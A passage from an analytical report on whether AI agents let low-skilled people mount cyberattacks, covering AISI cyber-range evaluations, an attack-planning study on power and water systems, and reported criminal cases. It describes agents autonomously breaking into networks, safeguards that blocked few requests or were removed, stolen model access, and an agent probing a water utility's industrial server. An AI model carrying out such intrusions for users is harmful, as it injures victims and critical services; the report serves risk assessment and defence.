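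Capture-the-flag challenges also make success unusually easy to check, because finding the hidden string proves that the attack worked. An amateur who attacks a real organisation has no such proof, and may not know whether the agent's report is true, whether defenders have noticed the intrusion, or whether changing a setting at a water plant will have the effect the agent predicts. These studies did not test such judgements, since none of their targets had active defenders or physical machinery.

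Most of the "novices" also had some exposure to technology. They included Meta employees, computer science students and people with years of IT experience. People without such a background might gain more from an agent because they start with less, or gain nothing because they can't set it up or tell it what they need. Researchers could test this by giving a 2026 agent to such people and comparing them with a control group, but none of these studies did so.

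## Tests of AI agents on simulated networks and industrial plants

The more of an attack an AI agent can complete by itself, the less its user has to know. RAND's re-test suggested that agents were getting close to completing attacks alone, but its exercises led the agent through each attack one question at a time. Other researchers have given agents a simulated network and a goal, and let them work out the steps with no human participants.

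### From single tasks to whole networks

AISI has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. It began by questioning chatbots, then used capture-the-flag challenges, and later built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or testing attack and defence. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts single-skill tasks into four levels by the experience a person would typically need. The lowest is for a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with little knowledge of cybersecurity. Apprentice tasks require one to three years in the field, practitioner tasks three to ten years, and expert tasks more than ten.

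Models have advanced through these levels quickly. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that success on apprentice tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It scored about 85 per cent on apprentice tasks, with a much smaller computing budget, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did about as well, scoring 71.4 per cent on expert tasks compared with 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks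 among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

These scores are a poor guide to whole attacks. In a Hack The Box contest in April 2025, AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easy challenges and matched the human teams on them. Humans did far better than the AI teams on the last challenges, which had several steps, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025). The scores can also make a whole attack look harder than it is. If every step of a 32-step attack were as hard as an expert challenge, a model that solved 73 per cent of expert challenges would finish the attack about once in 24,000 attempts. Mythos Preview finished a 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so most of the steps must have been much easier than an expert challenge.

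*CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, distinguishes three levels of test. A single task measures a basic skill, but not the ability to order steps or adapt to surprises. A path is a sequence of steps along one branch of an attack, so it also tests planning, but it covers only part of an operation. A campaign simulates a full attack with obstacles and several possible routes. AISI's first ranges are long paths because their designers planted the flaws in a particular sequence.

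### Steps, attempts and tokens

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to explore it, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and take over the whole network. AISI divides this into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps form nine milestones and the score rises as the agent reaches each one, so the score shows how far the agent got even if it didn't finish.

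The computing budget is measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and AISI allows up to 100 million per run on its ranges. This is far more text than a model can consider at once, so software condenses the agent's earlier work during the run. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit, so some runs may have failed only because the budget ran out.

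AISI usually gives each model ten attempts and reports the average number of steps completed and the number of complete runs. Ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty about a model's true success rate. If a model finishes 3 out of 10, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. A model that finishes none could still have a true success rate of up to about 31 per cent, so the fact that no model has completed a range is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds.

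### Results on "The Last Ones"

The table gives AISI's results on three ranges. "The Last Ones" is a weakly defended office network, "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial site, and "Zero Energy" is an office network with much stronger protection. A dash marks a combination with no reported result.

| Model and date of report | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, April 2026 | Average of 16 steps; no complete run | – | – |
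| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 complete; average of 22 steps | Not completed | – |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 complete | Not completed | – |
| Newer Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 6 of 10 complete | 3 of 10 complete | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, December 2026 | – | – | None complete |
| GPT-6 Astra, December 2026 | – | – | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | – | – | 12 of 12 complete |

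Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones". It completed an average of 22 steps per run, but its results varied widely. Three of its ten runs were complete and account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than the average for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview's main advantage seems to have been that it sometimes got past an obstacle in the second half of the attack and then completed the attack.

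The success rate rose from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10 in the newer version, but a difference this size could easily be due to chance. A small improvement in reliability could also explain it. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, an agent would need to succeed at each step about 96 per cent of the time to finish 30 per cent of its runs, and about 98 per cent of the time to finish 60 per cent. Real steps aren't equally hard, but the calculation shows why results on long ranges can change suddenly while a model's skill at each step improves gradually.

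When AISI first reported on GPT-5.5, less than a month after Mythos Preview, the model had completed 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI's May figure was 3 of 10, a change too small to be meaningful. But a second company had reached about the same level within weeks, which matters because restricting one company's model gives defenders little time if competitors can soon match it.

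### How fast feasible tasks are getting longer

AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its single-skill tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculated each model's "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

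If the horizon is now h and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

h × 2^(t/d).

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which would make it about 2.8 times as long after a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, which would make the horizon nearly six times as long after a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI said it was unclear whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

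The 4.7-month estimate doesn't depend heavily on any single model. When AISI left out one model at a time, the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate is also close to AISI's figure of 4.2 months for software tasks, which uses data from METR, a research non-profit. The evidence is weaker for the longest tasks. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tasks can't show at what length it would begin to fail.

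AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the budget on its ranges, because without that cap the best models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. The published horizons therefore understate what the models can do with more tokens. But they don't translate directly into the length of attack a model could carry out, because each task is self-contained and tests only some of the skills an attack requires. Preparation for the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid took at least six months, and an agent that can do a day's work on a practice task may be unable to coordinate a project of that kind.

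### A network with no planted route

A range with planted flaws can show whether an agent finds a route that the range's designers already know, but real companies try not to leave such a route. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, planted flaws make a test repeatable but limit what it can measure, while results from searching for flaws in real-world systems are hard to compare. *FrontierCyber* instead uses copies of real systems, gives every model the same starting conditions and goal, and lets the model choose its route.

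AISI also built Zero Energy without a planted route. It spent five months on the range with help from the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research networks. Its protections included a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on individual machines that detects hostile activity. The agent had to take control of the Windows systems in the research network, and AISI gave it no further guidance.

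GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, solved the range in all 12 attempts. AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 completed runs, and an unrelated technical problem cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

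GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, the one reported in headlines, took five hours and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. AISI saw both models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools, which no model had done on its earlier ranges. This weakens the idea that agents only repeat known attacks, and that an attacker with an unusual target would have to do the original thinking.

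Twelve successes out of twelve suggest a true success rate above about 74 per cent, and are much firmer evidence than 3 out of 10. But the models made all those attempts on the same network. If that network had one serious weakness, an agent that could find it once might find it every time, and the 12 runs would be poor evidence of how well the agent would do on another network.

At least one such weakness existed. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems directly, although AISI had meant them to break into outward-facing machines first. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that the models in effect started from "a position of assumed compromise", though without any passwords. The mistake doesn't explain the whole result, since the models still had to take control of the research network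 from there. AISI plans to correct it and to test agents from both outside and inside the network.

Other conditions also favoured the attacker. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it didn't work well on the simulated machines, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services, which most companies now use. It also had none of the old, forgotten equipment that accumulates in a real company, though such equipment would probably have made the attack easier.

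The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable claim about the models, which might have done better with larger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance. But their success rate against real companies could be lower, because a real company might have protections that this network lacked.

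### Networks without defenders

The most important protection missing from these tests is people who respond to an attack. "The Last Ones" also had no defensive software, and an agent was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. Zero Energy's defensive software could react automatically, but no person or AI system investigated suspicious activity or removed the intruder.

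A faster agent can be more dangerous to a defended network even if it gets no better at hiding, because defenders have less time to notice it. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders have a 10 per cent chance in each hour of noticing an agent and shutting it out. A run of 42.6 hours would then finish undisturbed about 1 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours and about 57 per cent for its fastest run. An agent that tried to avoid detection might have to work more slowly, which would cancel out some of this gain.

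Some evidence suggests that AI agents have improved less at evading detection than at other attack skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges that each test one skill. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on simulated network attacks, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 94 per cent, and 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85. It scored 52 per cent on evading detection, up from 51. Two models can't establish a trend, but evading detection is a plausible bottleneck, since its score stayed at about half while the other two reached the maximum.

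Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but not in fully hardened ones. This does not necessarily conflict with AISI's description of Zero Energy as a hardened network, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and AISI's network had one of its usual protections switched off and a mistake in its router.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the Zero Energy results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, and gave no evidence that it could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He added that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. In Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, he said the newest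 models could, and perhaps probably can, break into some British organisations on their own. He thought defenders could detect such an attack, but that detection would help only if they reacted in time.

Many small utilities have no security team to respond to an attack, so a test range without defenders may be fairly realistic for targets like the smaller Minnesota water systems that attackers reached in July 2026. The lack of defenders is a much stronger objection when the target is a large power company that monitors its network around the clock.

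### What an amateur would need to repeat the results

None of these tests involved an amateur. Specialists set up the agents, and AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. On Zero Energy, the instructions contained only the goal, so an amateur could in principle have written them. The amateur would still need a capable model without working safeguards, software to run it as an agent, and a way into the target.

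AISI tested the Astra models with their safeguards off, which the public can't do through OpenAI's service. In April, only about 50 companies had access to Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder. Open-weight models are the main way around such restrictions because anyone can download and modify them. Once they are downloaded, their developers can't monitor users or withdraw access. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

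These models were weaker than the best commercial ones, but AISI estimated in July 2026 that they lagged by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

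OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the lag stayed at 4 to 7 months, open-weight models would match it between January and April 2027. Haigh also expects them to reach this level during 2027. Either estimate could be too early. AISI measured the lag on models that hadn't yet matched Mythos Preview, and warned that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight developers will repeat the larger recent jumps.

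The cost of running a model is unlikely to stop many people. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The 20 hours of human work in "The Last Ones" would cost about $5,000 at the expert salary of $500,000 that Google DeepMind's researchers assumed. However, none of the three models finished the range, so their costs are not directly comparable with the human cost.

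The software around the model can matter as much as the model. The consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 models by how well they attacked a network, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th. When the firm connected the same model to a "harness", software that gives it hacking tools and keeps it on task, it rivalled Mythos, which had scored 67 points higher. The firm concluded that the danger comes from the whole system rather than the model, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen sells security services and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion fits the results of the university competition described earlier.

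An amateur who types a request into an ordinary chatbot may therefore get much less out of the model than the testers did, unless someone supplies a ready-made harness. AISI used a fairly simple agent program on "The Last Ones", so a better one might also have raised the scores there.

The agents also started with network access in both office ranges, by design in "The Last Ones" and by mistake in Zero Energy. An amateur would have to get that access first, though persistent attackers often do. Criminals had roughly full control of an office network when they locked the computers of the Irish health service, so the office ranges are most relevant to severe attacks of that type.

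### The industrial stage

AISI tests attacks on operational technology with a separate range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system and has seven steps. In April 2026 Mythos Preview couldn't complete it. The model got stuck in the IT sections, so the result is only weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. GPT-5.5 also failed to complete the range.

The newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI confirmed in May that no model had done so before. This is the strongest public evidence that current models can attack at least some industrial systems.

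The industrial range was still harder for the model than the office one. If its seven steps were equally hard and independent, the model would have to succeed at each step about 84 per cent of the time to finish 30 per cent of runs. The same calculation gives about 98 per cent for the same version on "The Last Ones". This comparison is rough because the steps in the two ranges may differ in size. Some of the industrial range's difficulty may again have come from its IT sections.

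Cooling Tower had no active defenders either, and an agent can retry more freely in a simulation than at a real plant. It also simulates only one site. Plants differ, so a model that succeeds at one may be unable to work out how another operates. The largest disasters would involve more than one site. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that a $100 billion attack on the US grid would require coordinated attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

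There are few other public tests on industrial systems, and they are small. In one, researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, worked with Anthropic and used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. They wanted to help defenders test their systems more often, and they finished in far less time than a human expert would have needed. But specialists directed the work, so it is evidence that AI makes experts faster. Anthropic was also describing its own product.

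In *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Ho tested four models on a pilot benchmark with a web application and a simulated water treatment system. Ho aimed to measure whether the agents could find weaknesses within a fixed time limit without interrupting the service. Most benchmarks ignore such interruptions, which an amateur's agent could cause by accident.

### Attack plans for power and water systems

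In October 2026, the cybersecurity company Frenos published a larger study of how well AI models plan attacks. It tested six leading commercial models and four open-weight ones, two of them American and two foreign. Frenos gave each model information about a target, the access an attacker already had, the actions available and the goal. The model had to put the actions in an order that would achieve the goal, and Frenos checked in a simulator whether the plan would have worked. The goals included attacks on electricity and water treatment systems.

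Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* divides the 16,980 tests into 13,884 single decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 runs in the simulator. The attempts at a complete plan matter most, and they made up about 15 per cent of the tests, an average of 252 per model.

| Group of models | Share of complete plans that Frenos judged successful |
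|---|---|
| Three strongest commercial models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other commercial models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

Each model made about 250 attempts, so chance can't explain gaps this large. But Frenos didn't name the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaker commercial ones were older, smaller or more likely to refuse. The best open-weight model planned better than three of the six commercial models. Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) reports the study's claim that it is only a matter of time before free models make such attacks easier, but the results don't establish when, or whether, that will happen.

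Frenos works in industrial security, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. An independent group could reduce that concern by repeating the study with named models. Frenos acknowledged important limits, including that it hadn't shown a model finding a target or attacking real equipment by itself.

The scores measure one part of the industrial stage. In Assante and Lee's terms, the models had to work out how to attack the machinery after someone else had broken in and collected the engineering information. Few people have this skill, and an amateur who has stolen a plant's documents might not understand them. But Frenos also told the models which actions were available, so the task was closer to choosing and ordering actions than to designing an attack from raw documents.

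Some of the plans left out necessary steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have. A competent person could correct these mistakes, but an amateur might not notice them until the attack failed. This is why Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* emphasizes the difference between coverage (the share of attack routes for which a model produced a working plan at least once) and consistency (the share of all its attempts that worked).

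For example, suppose that for every route, a model produces a working plan in one attempt out of three. Its coverage is close to 100 per cent after enough attempts, but its consistency is only 33 per cent. An expert can ask for ten plans and pick out a good one. An amateur who can't tell them apart, and has no simulator to test them on, has to choose at random and will pick a bad one two times out of three. Models with consistency scores around 90 per cent are therefore more worrying in the hands of amateurs than models with high coverage alone, because their users would seldom need to recognise a bad plan.

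An attacker with a sound plan still has most of the attack left to do. Suppose, for illustration, that an amateur has a 10 per cent chance of getting into a plant's network and obtaining the right documents, and a 20 per cent chance of carrying out a sound plan on the real equipment. If the amateur uses a model whose plans are sound 36 per cent of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 0.7 per cent of the time. If the plans are sound 90 per cent of the time, it succeeds 1.8 per cent of the time. The better model makes success two and a half times as likely, but the attack still fails more than 98 per cent of the time.

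## Reported attacks by low-skilled people using AI

The simulations involved no amateurs and no victims, but criminals have used AI against real organisations, some of which fix their security flaws and notice intruders. Investigators judged that several of these attackers had little skill of their own. Investigators learned about most of the attackers either because an AI company read what its users had typed or because an attacker left working files where somebody else could find them.

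### A ransomware seller who relied on Claude

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a person in Britain who had sold ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025. A basic version cost $400, a kit with software for managing victims cost $800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software cost $1,200. Anthropic concluded that the person was selling capable programs but couldn't write the encryption or fix faults without Claude.

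AI helped only with weaponization, and buyers still had to get the ransomware into a target's network. Anthropic banned the account and did not report any victims, so it is not publicly known whether the ransomware did any harm.

Outsiders also can't check Anthropic's judgement of the seller's skill, because Anthropic published pictures of the sales listings but not the conversations behind its conclusion. In a shorter summary, Anthropic (2025) wrote only that the seller "appears to have been dependent on AI". The full report also describes a Russian-speaking developer who knew Windows well and still relied heavily on Claude to write malware. Heavy use of AI is therefore poor evidence of low skill, unless the conversations show that the person couldn't do the work alone.

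If Anthropic is right, this seller was selling work that they lacked the skill to do themselves. Customers of a ransomware gang normally pay for an expert's work and for help when something breaks. A seller who can't fix faults without Claude can't provide that help after losing their account, unless another model can take Claude's place.

Another criminal in the report seems to have done more harm, but probably also had more skill. This person used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and threatened to publish the stolen data. Claude looked for exposed machines, collected passwords, picked out valuable data and worked out how much each victim could pay. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000, and Anthropic didn't report whether anyone paid. But the criminal had written Claude a guide to their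 preferred methods, which a beginner wouldn't have had. The case is therefore better evidence that AI lets one criminal do the work of several than that it lets an amateur carry out such attacks.

### Weak passwords on 600 firewalls

Early in 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, devices that control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, in over 55 countries. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), by Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, attributes the campaign to one person or a small group, probably seeking money. AWS's investigators could see the operation in detail because the attacker had stored attack plans, victims' settings and the code for the tools on a publicly readable server.

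The attacker logged in through firewall management pages that the owners had left open to the internet, with weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, and did not need to exploit a software flaw. The attacker then used each firewall's settings to get more passwords and map the network behind it.

The attacker used AI models from at least two companies to write tools, draft step-by-step plans and suggest what to do next. The attacker once gave a model the complete layout of a victim's network and asked how to reach machines that the existing tools couldn't. In several organisations, the attacker copied the whole database of scrambled user passwords and then targeted the backup servers, as criminals often do before they lock a victim's files. Amazon does not report any use of ransomware.

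Amazon rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium. It had better evidence for this than most investigators have, because the attacker's notes recorded repeated failures. Many targets had already installed the relevant updates or closed the way in. The models' instructions were technically accurate, but when a network didn't match the plan, the attacker couldn't fix the tools or think of another approach. When defences were good, the attacker gave up and looked for an easier victim.

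The investigators also pointed to clumsy code, with comments that merely restated what the code did. This is much weaker evidence. It suggests that a model wrote the code and nobody tidied it, but a skilled person in a hurry might also leave it that way.

The figure of 600 overstates the campaign's success. It counts firewalls, and some organisations had several. Amazon says the attacker got deep into "multiple" organisations but gives no number, so the share of break-ins that led to deeper access could be small. Weak passwords got the attacker through the early stages on a huge scale, but the attacker then struggled wherever a network had ordinary protection.

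The chatbot users in RAND's trial seem to have got stuck at about the same point as this attacker. An agent might have helped the attacker overcome some of those failures, but it couldn't have undone the victims' updates.

### Fourteen companies and 1,000 recorded sessions

The case closest to an amateur with a capable agent comes from *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* by OALABS, a small security research group. The attacker broke into a server belonging to an acquaintance of the researchers and installed Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on it to attack others. The owner noticed, copied the attacker's entire working folder and gave it to them. The folder contained records of more than 1,000 sessions, including the attacker's instructions and the models' reasoning, and showed that the attacker had broken into at least 14 companies.

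The attacker often typed only a few vague words. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), Claude then studied the target, found possible flaws, wrote code to exploit them, checked that the access worked and collected the data. The agent did the kind of repair and improvisation that the firewall attacker could not. The models were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which OALABS described as at least a generation behind the best ones. Their safeguards sometimes failed and blocked very few of the requests.

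The attack seems to have stalled before it made any money. Claude estimated what each company's stolen data was worth, and the attacker eventually got a list of ways to profit from it, including extortion and selling the data. But the records don't confirm that he earned anything. This supports the Golden Gate Institute's point about "softer" skills, though a saboteur wouldn't need them.

The researchers inferred low skill from the attacker's vague instructions and his carelessness: he once asked Claude to improve his CV, which had his full name on it. But a skilled person may also be careless, and may keep instructions short after learning that the agent needs no more. The better evidence of low skill is that the agent supplied most of the method in session after session.

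Even so, this man already had criminal experience. The Claude installation had belonged to a software developer whose server he had broken into, and his folder held several other stolen copies. Help Net Security reports that he appeared to hijack other people's agents routinely. According to the logs, he had used Claude when breaking into the developer's server, so his experience may itself have depended on AI. He is closer to the NCSC's lowest group, people who already hack but do it badly, than to the volunteers in the experiments.

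### A hundred websites at $50 each

In October 2026 Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge watched a much larger campaign as it happened. He had been searching the internet for exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source program that divides a problem among several AI agents, and found about two dozen in criminal use. *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, describes the busiest user as a Chinese-speaking hacker who began on 25 September. By mid-October this person's agents had targeted more than 1,200 websites, mostly online shops, and broken into more than 100.

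The hacker appears to have combined Anthropic's Claude Code with an inexpensive model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or $50 per success. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026) adds that a single job cost about $5, counting failed and abandoned attempts, and that a successful job took just under 23 hours. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes that these figures are estimates. They leave out the operator's time and the cost of servers.

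About one attempt in 12 succeeded. That rate is excellent for a thief who will accept any online shop as a target, but someone who wants to get into one particular company would have an 11 in 12 chance of failing if it is as poorly protected as the average target. This matters for infrastructure, where an attacker with a specific aim has far fewer suitable targets. Success rates also depend on who the targets are. The Chinese state-backed group whose campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 aimed at about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies, and got into only a few.

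The harm at the websites is still unclear. Fagerland thought the hacker wanted lasting access to shops and their payment systems to steal later. Reuters couldn't establish whether the hacker had taken any data. The tractor maker Deere said it had no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information, and SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the attack had affected only a separate product-support site. Two smaller companies confirmed break-ins, but most of the listed victims didn't reply, so the evidence for the total of 100 is largely the hacker's own records.

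Nobody knows how skilled this hacker was. A beginner could have typed the instructions, which came to fewer than 100 Chinese characters, but might not have known the attack methods they listed as preferred. Running 14 control panels takes some technical ability, though leaving them open to strangers was a bad mistake.

The agents did some difficult work. When they found no weakness in one large company's main application, they searched public records for related systems and found a control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they had exploited a subtle flaw in it. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* takes its title from a NorForge researcher's comment on this episode ("script kiddie" is slang for a beginner who runs other people's tools). The comment is about the agents' work, so it doesn't show whether the person behind them was an amateur or an experienced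 criminal who preferred to let them work overnight.

The same doubt applies to an operator described by the security company CloudSEK. This person ran several AI agents at once, and the recovered files listed secretly created administrator accounts on more than 12,000 websites. That is far more than one person could do by hand, but the scale isn't evidence of low skill, because experienced criminals have always automated their work.

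### A hacktivist with 42 targets

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case with more definite harm. In spring 2026, one French-speaking person attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and companies that provide their software. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the person had broken into at least 14. For a month, the attacker ran the whole campaign using access to Claude stolen from other customers.

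AI helped the attacker with tasks ranging from finding targets to handling the stolen data. With Claude's help, the attacker developed an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in website software, and the exploit worked on at least four sites. The attacker took records of party members and donors, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications that included children's details. One break-in produced about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions. The attacker then built a search engine for the stolen material and put it on the dark web, where anyone could look up supporters of a political movement by name.

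This campaign achieved its intended effect, and publishing people's political views can put them in danger, but it didn't interrupt any service. Anthropic presents it as an example of AI turning "low-level" hacktivists into advanced attackers, but gives little evidence about what this person could do without AI. The attacker built custom software and directed several agents at once, so they may be a competent programmer who is new to hacking, or a capable hacker Anthropic hadn't encountered before.

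The same Anthropic report shows that a person's job or age is a poor guide to their skill. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage team were undergraduates, but they were studying computer and communication engineering, and one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. Their team used Claude to look for flaws in network equipment and found more than a dozen possible new ones in a month.

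### Attempts on infrastructure

The best-documented AI-assisted attack on infrastructure took place at a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico. An unknown attacker stole data from Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026, and the utility was one of the victims. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, recovered a large collection of the attacker's material and asked Dragos to examine the part about the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 files, mostly scripts written by AI.

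The attacker entered the utility's office network in January 2026 and had Claude explore it. The models did most of the technical work. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program to explore networks, collect passwords and move between machines, and kept revising it when something failed. OpenAI's models analysed the stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish.

The files contain no sign that the attacker had set out to reach the operational technology (OT). During the search, Claude found a server that connects industrial equipment to the office network and identified it as a possible way into the water system. It read the manufacturer's documentation, prepared lists of likely passwords and tried them in bulk, but none worked. Dragos saw no sign that the attacker had reached the OT.

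This is the only one of these cases in which investigators saw AI supply knowledge about industrial systems. Dragos found that the attacker showed no meaningful understanding of such systems, and without AI an amateur might have overlooked the server. But recognising an important computer is a small part of what the industrial stage (Assante and Lee's stage 2) requires, and the attack never got that far. If a password had worked, the attacker would have reached a screen for monitoring and controlling equipment, but would not have known what each change would do to the water supply.

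The attacker may also have failed for lack of interest. They were collecting government records and had no obvious reason to spend days on a locked control system. Someone who set out to damage the utility would probably have kept trying. However, a single password did keep the attacker out, and much simpler attacks have succeeded at other water utilities because no one had changed the factory-set password.

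Dragos's finding of low skill concerns only the attacker's industrial knowledge. The person ran a two-month campaign against several government bodies and may have been good at ordinary hacking. Dragos sells protection for industrial networks, and its report recommends the kind of monitoring it offers, but its conclusions are restrained. Dragos says that AI gave the attacker no new industrial capability, and that it hasn't seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure.

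The August 2026 US advisory on Siemens controllers mentions AI-generated scripts, which shows that concern about AI-assisted tools for attacking controllers is no longer confined to laboratories. The advisory is weak evidence about amateurs, because a professional who uses AI to save time produces the same kind of script as a beginner who couldn't have written one without AI.

In two other cases, evidently skilled attackers targeted infrastructure companies. In its 2025 report, Anthropic described a Chinese actor who used Claude for nine months and appears to have broken into major telecommunications providers in Vietnam, probably to spy. The actor showed expertise in several kinds of computer system. In its 2026 report, Anthropic said that criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, had broken into an energy company and claimed they could control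 the charging of electric cars at customers' homes. Anthropic did not say that they had tried to.

### How near the attackers came to severe harm

| Case | Apparent skill | How far the attacker got | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware seller | Low | Made programs and offered them for sale | No reported victims |
| Firewall campaign | Low to medium | Copied password databases and went after backups | Stolen passwords; no reported ransomware |
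| Fourteen companies | Low | Stole data and estimated its value | Stolen data; no confirmed profit |
| Online shops | Uncertain | Broke into more than 100 websites | Data theft not established |
| Hacktivist | Uncertain | Published stolen records | Exposure of personal and political information |
| Mexican water utility | No meaningful OT knowledge; otherwise unknown | Failed to log in to a server next to the OT | Stolen government data; no known OT breach |

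None of these attackers is known to have cut off a service that people depend on. The closest attempt on an industrial system got no further than a login page.

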